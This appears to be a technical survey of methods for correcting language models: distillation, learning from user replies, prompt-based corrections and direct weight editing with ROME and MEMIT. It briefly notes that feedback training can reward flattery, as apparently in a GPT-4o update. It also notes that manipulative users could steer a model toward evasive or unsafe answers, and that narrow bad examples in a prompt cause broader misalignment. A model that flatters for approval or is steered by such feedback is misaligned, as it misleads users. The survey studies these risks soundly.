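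Training a model on the sentence "Engineers want short answers" makes it more likely to write that sentence, whereas context distillation trains it to write short answers. According to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), ordinary fine-tuning on a prompt changes which text the model predicts, while prompting leads it to produce text that fits the prompt.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) start with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher sees a request with detailed instructions and may reason step by step before it answers. The student sees the request with little or no instruction, and gradient steps reduce the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's. Nobody has to write example answers. For the untested database queries, the company would instruct the teacher to test queries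 first, collect its responses to many requests, and train the student to respond the same way without the instruction.

On ten language tasks, the student scored 9.0 before training, when it had no information about which task to do, and 34.7 afterwards. The teacher scored 43.4, so the student recovered about three quarters of the benefit of the instructions, and running it took 11 times fewer tokens. In a separate test on writing database queries, distilling eight worked examples into the weights beat ordinary training on the same examples by 9%.

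Distillation can also attach an instruction to the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform a different task for each index number, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each task came with only its own kind of text, the model still did the text's usual task 61% of the time when given the wrong number, because it had learned to recognise the text. Mixing the kinds of text across all the numbers cut this to 16%. Similarly, if a company distils "be brief for engineers" using only engineering questions, the model may learn to be brief whenever the topic is engineering.

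### Training the model to expect a comment

Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy learns to predict an answer from the request and the comment the answer received. After training, a user starts the request with the comment they would like to give, and the model writes an answer that should deserve that comment.

If c is the comment, the policy that this training aims for is

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

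where P(c | x, y) is the probability that a reviewer would make comment c about answer y. Suppose the original model writes a concise answer 10% of the time and a wordy one 90% of the time, and that reviewers would write "correct and concise" about 90% of the concise answers and 10% of the wordy ones. The two products are both 0.09, so a model given that comment should write each kind of answer half the time.

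Training has an offline and an online stage.

1. Offline, the original model answers each question several times, and a reviewer comments on a correct answer and an incorrect one. The model then trains on all the answers, good and bad, with their comments placed before the request.
2. Online, the model receives a favourable comment with each new request and tries to write an answer that fits. The reviewer comments on what it actually wrote, and the model trains on the answer paired with this new comment. An answer that was supposed to earn praise but earned criticism therefore becomes an example of what earns criticism.

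With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the offline stage raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests only from 27.0% to 28.8%, while imitating correct answers alone reached 30.4%. After the online stage, the model reached 38.7%, about level with GRPO at 38.4%. On three tests of general reasoning, it reached 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method that used scores.

The trained model responds to the comment it receives. On one mathematics test, it got 68.5% right when the comment was favourable and 17.1% when it was scathing. A standard instruction-following model scored about 77% with either comment. The trained model could therefore still give good answers after training on bad ones.

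The results show that written feedback can do about as well as scores on tasks where scores already work, but not yet that it does better where scores work badly. GPT-5-nano, not people, wrote the comments, and the researchers chose the offline examples by correctness and used numerical scores to decide which comments were favourable. Comments in the style of an ordinary user gave 32.8% on the mathematics tests, compared with 35.3% for those in the style of a professional reviewer under the same settings.

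Comments about length made training unstable. When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise and shortened them again. Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing such comments, but this fix would not help a company whose engineers have asked for short answers.

Training on written feedback also leaves the incentive to please in place. The formula above gives the same policy as the KL-penalised reinforcement learning objective with β set to 1 and the reward set to the log-probability of praise. Correct answers usually earn praise in mathematics, but where flattery earns it, as it probably did in the GPT-4o update, this method would have the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings.

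### Learning from the user's next message

Most users never write a review, but many react to an answer in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses these replies directly. Its method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), is based on the observation that a model can often identify what it should have written once it has seen the user's complaint.

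Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's reply. SDPO calculates the probability of each token of y twice. The first time, the model sees only x and the earlier tokens of the answer. The second time it also sees o, with a note saying that this is a future message from the user that should guide the answer. The advantage of token i is the logarithm of the ratio:

A_i = log[ π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

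where y_<i stands for the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, the next time the model sees x without o.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60, but gives it 0.06 when the objection is included in its context. The advantage is log(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3, so training strongly discourages the comma that begins the unwanted explanation. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.84, its advantage is about +0.18, and training slightly reinforces it. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same advantage, so it would have penalised the correct "YES" too.

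SDPO is equivalent, on average, to context distillation with the user's reply as the context. The teacher is the model with the reply in view, the student is the same model without it, and each update moves the student closer to the teacher. Unlike in the method of Snell and colleagues, the student learns from mistakes in an answer already written instead of imitating the teacher's own answers. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which uses SDPO as a baseline, points out that on logged conversations SDPO needs no newly generated answers, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or reward model.

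### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models, each with 4 to 8 billion weights, on WildFeedback, a set of real conversations that earlier researchers had selected because users seemed to complain or ask for changes. About 14,000 of the conversations contained a user's reply to an answer, and these yielded around 50,000 combinations of conversation, answer and reply.

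The table gives each model's scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the model's answers over a reference model's, with a correction for length. IFEval measures how often the model follows instructions that a program can check. One Arena-Hard column covers difficult mathematics and coding requests, and the other covers creative writing. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

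| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after imitation training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
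| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Fifteen of the 20 scores rose by more than 0.1 points and four hardly changed. The only clear decline was the smallest model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts, which fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Several of the gains are under half a point and have no margins of error, so the evidence is much stronger for the two Qwen models than for the two Olmo models.

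Copying the logged answers doesn't explain the improvement, because plain fine-tuning on them cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. That drop is unsurprising, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers and users were unhappy in more than half of the conversations. SDPO's gains are more impressive given that logs from another model are usually risky training material. But the researchers didn't run DPO or GRPO on the same conversations, so the results don't show that SDPO improves a model more than using a reward model would.

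Training on conversations selected for useful feedback raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score by 2.6 points. A random sample of the same size raised it by only 1.4 and lowered the model's score on the hard prompts by 0.6. Irrelevant replies seem to have little effect on SDPO. When the user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero. When the user asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received large negative advantages.

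### Adapting to one user

A second set of experiments tested whether a model could learn one user's preferences. Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a simulated user who liked short, casual answers suited to beginners. After 50 replies, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies, more than 95% of the time. The trained model matched or beat the original even when the original's prompt stated the user's preferences. When the researchers reversed those preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

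Qwen3-8B also learned three compatible preferences, including dislikes of emojis and filler praise. It learned them in turn, over 500 exchanges each, and largely kept the earlier ones.

The simulated users were easier to learn from than real ones. Another language model played the user and was told to react only to its assigned style preference, and the judge was given the same description of that preference. The judge was also told to ignore whether the answers were correct, so these tests could not reveal any loss of accuracy. To give the engineers short answers, the company would also need to keep their updates separate from everyone else's, perhaps in their own LoRA adapter. Otherwise the engineers' replies would shorten the answers customers receive.

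### The theory behind SDPO

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect SDPO to serve users, which they describe as idealised. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that users choose their replies in proportion to e^r, where r is a hidden reward, weighted by how common each reply is. The second is that a model which sees the reply updates its answer by Bayes' rule:

π_θ(y | x, o) ∝ π_θ(y | x) × P(o | x, y)

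Under these assumptions, the average advantage of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus log Z(x, y). In the derivation of DPO, the corresponding term was the same for every answer to a request, so it cancelled. Here Z also depends on the answer, so the answer with the highest average advantage may not be the one with the highest reward.

The second assumption also predicts the wrong direction of change in the YES-or-NO example. The objection "I said YES or NO only" is most likely to follow an answer that ignored the instruction, so by Bayes' rule it should make "YES, water is wet" more probable. A real model makes that answer less probable because it follows the objection as an instruction instead of using it as evidence of what it wrote. The feedback-conditional policy does follow the Bayesian reading, which is why it gives bad answers when conditioned on a scathing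 comment. The case for SDPO therefore rests on its experiments.

The paper also warns that SDPO cannot tell honest replies from manipulative ones. A user who keeps rewarding evasive or unsafe answers could steer the model towards them, and a customer who wrongly insists on a 60-day refund period could teach the assistant an error.

### Are user replies too noisy?

Liu and colleagues found that feedback makes up more than half of users' later messages, but they doubt that it is good for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace ones that users had complained about, using either the request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained smaller models on the new answers. For a Vicuna model trained on one set of conversations, including the complaint raised the score on MT-Bench, a test with short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. It lowered the score on WildBench, which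 has longer and more detailed requests, from 28.0 to 23.4.

In direct comparisons, users' complaints did not seem to improve the answers. A reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint to the one written without it only 48% of the time even when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't. This suggests that a company could skip the users' replies and have a stronger model answer the requests again.

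Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the judges are mostly at fault. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by reversing a condition in a program or leaving out a crucial detail. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without simulated feedback explaining the error. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller, Qwen3-8B, fixed under half without feedback and about four fifths with it.

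Vaguer feedback also helped, but less. Telling the larger model only that something was wrong raised its success rate by about 3 points, and identifying the problem without giving a solution raised it by about 6. For the smaller model, the gains were about 10 and 17 points.

The researchers then looked at cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model acting as judge, should have preferred that version every time, but it did so 80.9% of the time for the smaller model's answers and only 54.6% for the larger model's. Judges did worse on errors that the larger model could not fix by itself, and they seemed to favour stylistic improvements over substantive corrections. Comparisons like those of Liu and colleagues can therefore miss the benefit of feedback on errors that a model cannot fix without it.

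The evidence from real conversations is less reliable. Feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But a complaint counted as resolved if the new answer addressed what the user said, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check only slightly better than chance on these conversations, whereas agreement on the planted errors was high.

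Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard about half of the real feedback because it did not apply to other people asking the same question. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. Training on that reply would teach a general assistant to guess at a preference nobody had stated. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their poor results on detailed requests. User replies carry information a model would otherwise miss, but a company has to separate corrections from personal preferences before using them for everybody. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they expect their finding to carry over to training but did not test this.

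The value of the reply is clearer in the refund period example. The assistant cannot work out from its old weights that the company has changed its policy, no matter how capable it is, but a customer or employee can tell it.

### Dependence on in-context ability

Methods that use the words of a comment directly need a model that can understand them, and most need one that can already apply a comment given in its context. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, a version with 6.7 billion weights did so 8.2% of the time, and the smallest versions did so less than 2% of the time. Current small models are far better at following such instructions, but the methods still depend on this ability. Snell and colleagues found that explanations improved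 a distilled model most on the tasks where they had already helped when included in the prompt, with a correlation of 0.75.

SDPO fits this pattern. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the weaker gains and the one decline in their table come from models less able to interpret a user's reply. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that in mathematics training without user replies, SDPO reduced a Qwen3-8B model's score to zero within 20 steps. That model had not learned to follow instructions. SDPO also suppresses words such as "wait", which models use when they check their reasoning, and this may have contributed to the failure. Results with agents have been mixed too, and *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest gains from this kind of self-distillation.

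If the model cannot use a comment in context, the probabilities it produces with that comment are a poor training target, and training towards them may make it worse. A company can easily check for this before training. If the assistant still submits an untested query after reading "You should have tested this first", self-distillation on that comment will not teach it anything useful. Even when the model follows a comment well, training on it may also change how the model responds to requests the comment was not meant for.

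Developers can also train a model to use comments. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) had a student model solve mathematics problems while a teacher model that knew the answer corrected it. They trained the student with GRPO, rewarding conversations that ended in a correct solution. A student trained this way on conversations of at most four turns continued to benefit from corrections for up to ten turns. Before training, corrections did not consistently raise the probability the student assigned to the right answer, but they did for a student trained on successful ten-turn conversations.

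The skill carried over between mathematics and programming in both directions. When a user revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece, the training raised accuracy from 62.7% to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after reinforcement learning on single answers. Cook and colleagues worked only with problems whose solutions a program can check, so their results don't show whether the same training would help a model make better use of an expert's comments on innovativeness.

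## The case for putting examples in the prompt

A company whose model can already follow a comment in its context could leave the comment there and skip the training.

The correction would then take effect on the next request. If it proved wrong, the company could delete it and get the old behaviour back at once, whereas OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. The method also works on models whose weights are closed.

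Putting examples in the prompt can also correct the model's behavior for one group without changing it for anyone else. If only the engineers' prompts include examples of short answers, the model processes a customer's request with the same context and weights as before, so the probabilities of its answers cannot change. To guarantee this with training, the engineers would need a separate adapter.

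### Storing and retrieving corrections

A company soon collects more corrections than it wants to put in every prompt. The usual procedure therefore selects the relevant ones:

1. When a user corrects an answer, store the correction with the request that prompted it.
2. When a new request arrives, search the store for similar requests.
3. If one is similar enough, place its correction before the new request. Otherwise, send the request unchanged.

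*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) is an early version of this, built around GPT-3. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the system compares the lists.

Suppose a customer asks "How long do I have to return this?", the assistant answers 14 days, and an employee replies "The refund period is now 30 days." The system stores the question and the employee's reply. The next customer asks whether a kettle bought 20 days ago can still be returned. If this question has a similarity of 0.81 to the stored one and the threshold is 0.75, the system adds the employee's reply to the prompt, and the assistant can work out that the kettle qualifies. A question about opening hours scores 0.20, so the system adds nothing to its prompt.

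A question about the deadline for reporting damage might score 0.78, in which case the assistant reads a correction that doesn't apply. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would keep the correction out, but raising it to 0.85 would also keep it out of the kettle case, where it is needed. A higher threshold therefore improves locality but reduces generality.

MemPrompt mostly dealt with a different kind of error, in which the model misunderstands the request. Asked "What word is similar to good?", GPT-3 answered with a word that sounds similar, "wood". Madaan and colleagues had the model state its understanding of each question along with its answer, so that users could spot a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer. They also put a few clarified questions in the prompt to show the model how to use a clarification.

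On questions about synonyms, homophones and other word relations, GPT-3 understood the request 37% of the time without the stored corrections and 98% with them. Filling the prompt with the most recent corrections, relevant or not, reached 80% and cost about three times as much. But on word scrambles, the two approaches did about equally well.

Finding the right correction was harder when the task was to judge whether everyday behaviour was acceptable. Filing a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to authority, but the descriptions share few words. Madaan and colleagues trained a model to predict what feedback a new situation would call for, then searched for the stored feedback closest to that prediction. Accuracy was 34.4% without stored feedback, 38.5% with an ordinary search and 45.2% with this method. The innovativeness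 reviewer would have the same problem, since two proposals can be innovative for the same reason but look very different.

The users in these tests were simulated, honest and served one at a time. A real company would have to record who gave each correction and retrieve it only for the right people. Madaan and colleagues proposed the store as a buffer between rounds of retraining, not as a replacement for training. Retraining could then use the feedback the store had collected.

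### Is alignment training mostly about style?

Some researchers go further and claim that a prompt can replace alignment training altogether. They draw on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on ordinary text, and that later training mostly teaches a style of answering.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with their aligned versions. They had an aligned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 requests and checked, at each token, which token the base model would have chosen given the same request and the answer so far. The aligned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and they shrank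 as the answer went on.

Counting tokens understates what training does, though, because a single token can change the whole answer. Changing the "30" in "You can return it within 30 days" can make the answer wrong, and a single "cannot" can turn help into a refusal. The base model also had the opening of the aligned answer to build on, so the figures show only that it can continue a good answer, not that it would have started one.

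An example in the prompt might supply that start. Lin and colleagues built on this idea with URIAL, a method that puts the same general instructions and three worked examples (1,011 tokens in total) before every request. The example answers restate the question, list their points and end with a friendly summary.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5. The base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. The base version of Llama-2-70B also scored slightly higher with URIAL than its aligned version (4.74 against 4.67), but the smaller Llama-2-7B scored lower (4.33 against 4.47).

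The style of the examples made a large difference. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples and 3.72 with examples retrieved to match each request. Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL for every purpose, and thought that models might still need training for programming, mathematics and agent tasks.

### Examples compared with fine-tuning

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, which asks a follow-up to each question and scores answers from 1 to 10.

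| Model | Base version with URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The gap was small for the two models on which URIAL had first done well and much larger for the others in the table. Low scores on follow-up questions accounted for much of it. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, probably because URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. When the researchers added one to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

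Part of URIAL's success also came from its settings for choosing tokens, which always take the most likely token and penalise repetition. With these settings and no examples, a base Mistral model scored about 6.5 on first questions, and 7.0 with URIAL. The general instructions made no clear difference.

The answer in each example had to match its question. With six examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on first questions, but only 2.13 when the researchers moved each answer to the next question. Earlier work had found that random labels do little harm in classification. Mismatched answers evidently do more harm in open-ended tasks, so a mismatched correction could be worse than none.

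Zhao and colleagues then compared the two methods on the same data, using up to about 250 examples in the prompt and up to 4,000 for fine-tuning. On first questions, Mistral did equally well with either method up to about 50 examples, and better with fine-tuning beyond that. Llama-3.1-8B did better with 3 to 30 examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on the same number, and matching the best prompt took at least 2,000 fine-tuning examples.

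Results from prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. Choosing examples well helped more than adding more of them. One example, picked by testing 100 candidates, raised Llama's score from 6.95 to 7.61. On follow-up questions, however, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, even though the training data contained no follow-ups. Examples of single exchanges made the base models worse at follow-ups than they were with no examples.

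This is good evidence that prompting can compete with training for a company with a few dozen corrections. The limit of 10 to 30 examples may not apply, because Zhao and colleagues were teaching base models to follow instructions in general, whereas a company usually starts with a model that already does. They also cite work in which performance on translation, summarisation and classification kept improving with many more examples.

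### Changing a fact in the prompt

When a fact changes, the model's weights still hold the old version. Stating the new fact in the prompt usually works, but the model may then apply it too widely. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds examples that show the model where a new fact applies and where it doesn't. Each example contains a change to some other fact, a question and the answer.

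Suppose the company's examples concern a delivery charge that has risen to £5. There are three types:

- A copy example asks what delivery costs and answers £5.
- An update example asks the same thing in other words, such as "What will I pay to have it sent?", and also answers £5.
- A retain example asks what gift wrapping costs and gives the price that hasn't changed.

The system retrieves the 32 examples most similar to the new fact and places them before it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a set of new facts that models are unlikely to know already because many of them are false. The neighbouring facts in the test share the old answer, just as the 14-day deadline for reporting damage shares its answer with the old refund period. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights:

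| Method | New fact, original wording | New fact, other wording | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact alone in the prompt | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| New fact with 32 examples | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| The same without retain examples | 100% | 99.8% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 99.9% | 96.4% | 11.9% |
| ROME, a model-editing method | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |

With the examples, prompting performed almost as well as ROME, and the retain examples did most to protect neighbouring facts. Choosing examples at random cut the share of neighbouring facts kept to 45.0%. The scoring is lenient, however, because an answer counts as correct if it is more probable than one particular wrong answer, even though the model might still say something else.

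Prompting also preserved the old fact better. The old answer's probability fell by more than half in 50.5% of cases with the examples and in 99.3% with ROME. An assistant may need the old answer for a customer who bought something before the refund period changed, although putting the date of the change in the correction would be simpler.

The 2023 method worked less well on a newer small model, Llama-3.2-3B, when Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The new fact prevailed over the old one 78% of the time, and the model kept 52% of neighbouring facts.

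Wang and colleagues improved on this by training the retriever with GRPO while keeping the language model frozen. An earlier trained retriever, rewarded only when the model favoured the new fact over the old one, had learned to drop the retain examples. With that retriever, 87.1% of edits succeeded, but the model kept only 41.0% of neighbouring facts. Adding penalties for lost neighbours and for failures on reworded questions raised these figures to 91.1% and 63.4%, while success on reworded questions stayed about the same. The retriever also worked on a Mistral model without retraining. They acknowledge that the share of neighbouring facts kept is still low, and attribute this to the limits of in-context learning.

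These errors can occur only when the correction is in the prompt. Retrieval therefore protects a question about opening hours completely, but protects a question about damaged goods much less, because it resembles the stored one. Examples can also affect unrelated requests in the same prompt. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples of bad behaviour led models from four families to give misaligned answers to harmless questions on other subjects.

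Prompting also becomes harder as the number of facts grows. *EVEDIT* (2024) reports that in-context learning did best with a few edits but much worse with more. With 59 edits, it did worse than fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same facts. Zheng and colleagues suggest retrieving only the facts each request needs, which makes the quality of the search even more important.

### Copying or learning from rewards

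A company might also put the assistant's own attempts in the prompt, with a rating for each. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical score after every answer and included all its earlier answers and scores in the next prompt. The answers improved as this record grew, even when the same model supplied the scores. They concluded that the model was doing reinforcement learning without any change to its weights.

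A simpler explanation is that the model may be imitating the attempts it sees, with little influence from the scores. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) changed the scores to distinguish between the two explanations. If the model learns from scores, false ones should make its performance much worse.

In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made repeated attempts at programming problems and at tasks in a simulated science laboratory. Its prompt contained earlier attempts with true scores, reversed scores, random scores or no scores. All four versions beat independent attempts made with no record of earlier ones. Random scores and missing scores did about as well as true ones, and reversed scores did only slightly worse on the programming problems. But the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from true scores. On one programming test, the results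 are consistent, within the margin of error, with true scores raising the share of checks passed by up to 10 percentage points over random scores.

Attempts accumulated differently in each version, so a second experiment gave six models the same five attempts and changed only the scores. Showing the attempts with true scores helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem. True scores beat both random and reversed scores in only 14 of these 147, and some of those 14 could be due to luck.

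To measure copying directly, the researchers then showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten of its earlier programs for a problem, sampled 500 new ones and counted how many had the same structure as a program in the prompt.

| What the prompt contained | New programs matching an earlier one |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% |
| Earlier programs without scores | 34.3% |
| Earlier programs with true scores | 30.5% |
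| Earlier programs, all marked as failures | about 27% |
| Earlier programs and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |
| A written summary of the earlier programs | about 12% |

Showing the programs roughly doubled the copying, and marking them all as failures removed only part of the increase. The scores did have some effect. Including the lowest-scoring program in the prompt, without any scores, multiplied the probability of each of its tokens by about 1.52 on average. Adding the true scores lowered this factor to 1.43, while reversing the program's score to make it look like the best raised it to 1.61. Both changes are in the direction expected from reinforcement learning, but they are small compared with the effect of showing the program at all.

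A program's position in the list mattered more than its score. Moving the best program to the end raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to more than 13%.

On programming problems, attempts with shuffled lines or an inserted error helped as much as intact ones, whereas attempts at other problems did much worse. Kwon and colleagues conclude that attempts must be relevant to the task but needn't be correct. The laboratory results support only the second claim. Shuffled attempts did no worse there either, but attempts at other tasks scored about the same as the model's own history.

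Filling the prompt with failed queries labelled "0" is therefore a risky way to teach the assistant to test its queries, because it also makes the assistant more likely to repeat the failed ones. The company would do better to show a session where the assistant tested a query and repaired it, and to put that session last. It can still use scores to choose which attempts to show. Kwon and colleagues found that prompts containing the highest-scoring attempts did better than prompts containing the lowest-scoring ones.

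If a failed query has to appear in the prompt, a written explanation of what went wrong should accompany it. When the prompt contained both the earlier programs and a written summary of their errors, the copying rate was 18%, close to the rate with no programs. Words may also work better than numbers as labels. In the laboratory tasks, reversing labels such as "failure" and "success" did more harm than reversing numerical scores, which suggests that the words influenced the model more.

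The copying measurements come from a single model with 9 billion weights. None of the experiments included the largest models, which may make better use of scores. The experiments also left out the kind of record that MemPrompt keeps, which pairs a request with a person's correction and omits the failed answer, so the model has no mistake to copy.

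## The case for editing the model's weights directly

A correction in the prompt works only if the system retrieves it, and the model has to read it again every time. A direct edit avoids both problems. The company calculates one small change to the weights, and from then on the assistant answers "30 days" in every conversation. The effects of training also last, but a direct edit can start from a one-sentence correction.

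The best early evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing). They used it to insert false facts from the CounterFact dataset into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For neighbouring facts, the true answer was still more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer installed the new facts just as reliably, but the figure for neighbouring facts fell to 40.4%.

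### A feed-forward layer as a memory

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has a hidden state, a list of numbers representing what the model has computed about it so far. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix (a table of weights), applies a simple function to the result, and multiplies the output by a second matrix, W.

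*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a lookup table. On this view, the layer's first matrix detects patterns in the text, and the second favours the tokens that tend to follow them. ROME similarly treats the numbers entering the second matrix, W, as a key, k, and the numbers leaving it as a value, v = Wk. The key for "Space Needle" identifies the tower, and the value carries facts about it, such as its location in Seattle. To change a fact, an editor changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

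Meng and colleagues searched for these memories with a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one hidden state restored to its original value, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

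Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. These results led the researchers to edit the middle feed-forward layers.

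### The ROME update

ROME first finds the key by placing the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the keys at its last token. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the new answer probable, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". Neither step changes any weights. The third step does:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records how keys vary together in ordinary text, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia. Of all the changes that make k produce exactly v, this one disturbs the stored pairs least. If C is the identity matrix, meaning that keys vary equally and independently in every direction, it is also the smallest possible change to W:

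W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

In a small example memory, keys and values have two numbers each. A larger first number in a value makes the answer "14" more likely, and a larger second number makes "30" more likely. The refund period has the key k = (1, 0) and the value (1, 0), and the company wants the value to be (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). The update also adds this change, multiplied by each key's first number, to the values of all other keys.

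| Key | What it could represent | Old value | Share of the change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Refund period | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Deadline for reporting damage | (1.4, 0) | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Exchange period | (1.4, 0) | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | Delivery time | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |

The memory's top answer for reporting damage is still 14 days, but by a much smaller margin. Its answer for the exchange period, whose key is closer to k, has wrongly changed to 30. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, so unrelated keys are less likely to overlap, but those of related subjects still can.

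The update has the same form as a LoRA adapter with an inner dimension of 1. It may change every weight in W, but two short lists of numbers describe it completely. A developer who saves those lists can subtract the edit later. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) suggests that an outsider could use the update's form to identify which layer was edited.

A ROME edit works in only one direction. If an edit teaches an assistant that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the assistant needs a separate edit to name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's landmark. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical method for large-scale updates.

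### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts in one calculation. The new keys form the columns of a matrix K₁, and the differences between the desired and current values form the columns of R. The change to W is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average product of old keys with themselves, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old knowledge counts, typically 15,000. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT minimises the combined squared error on old and new facts. With C₀ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT would move the refund period's value in the example only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The value for the damage deadline would then move by 0.3 of the full change instead of 0.6.

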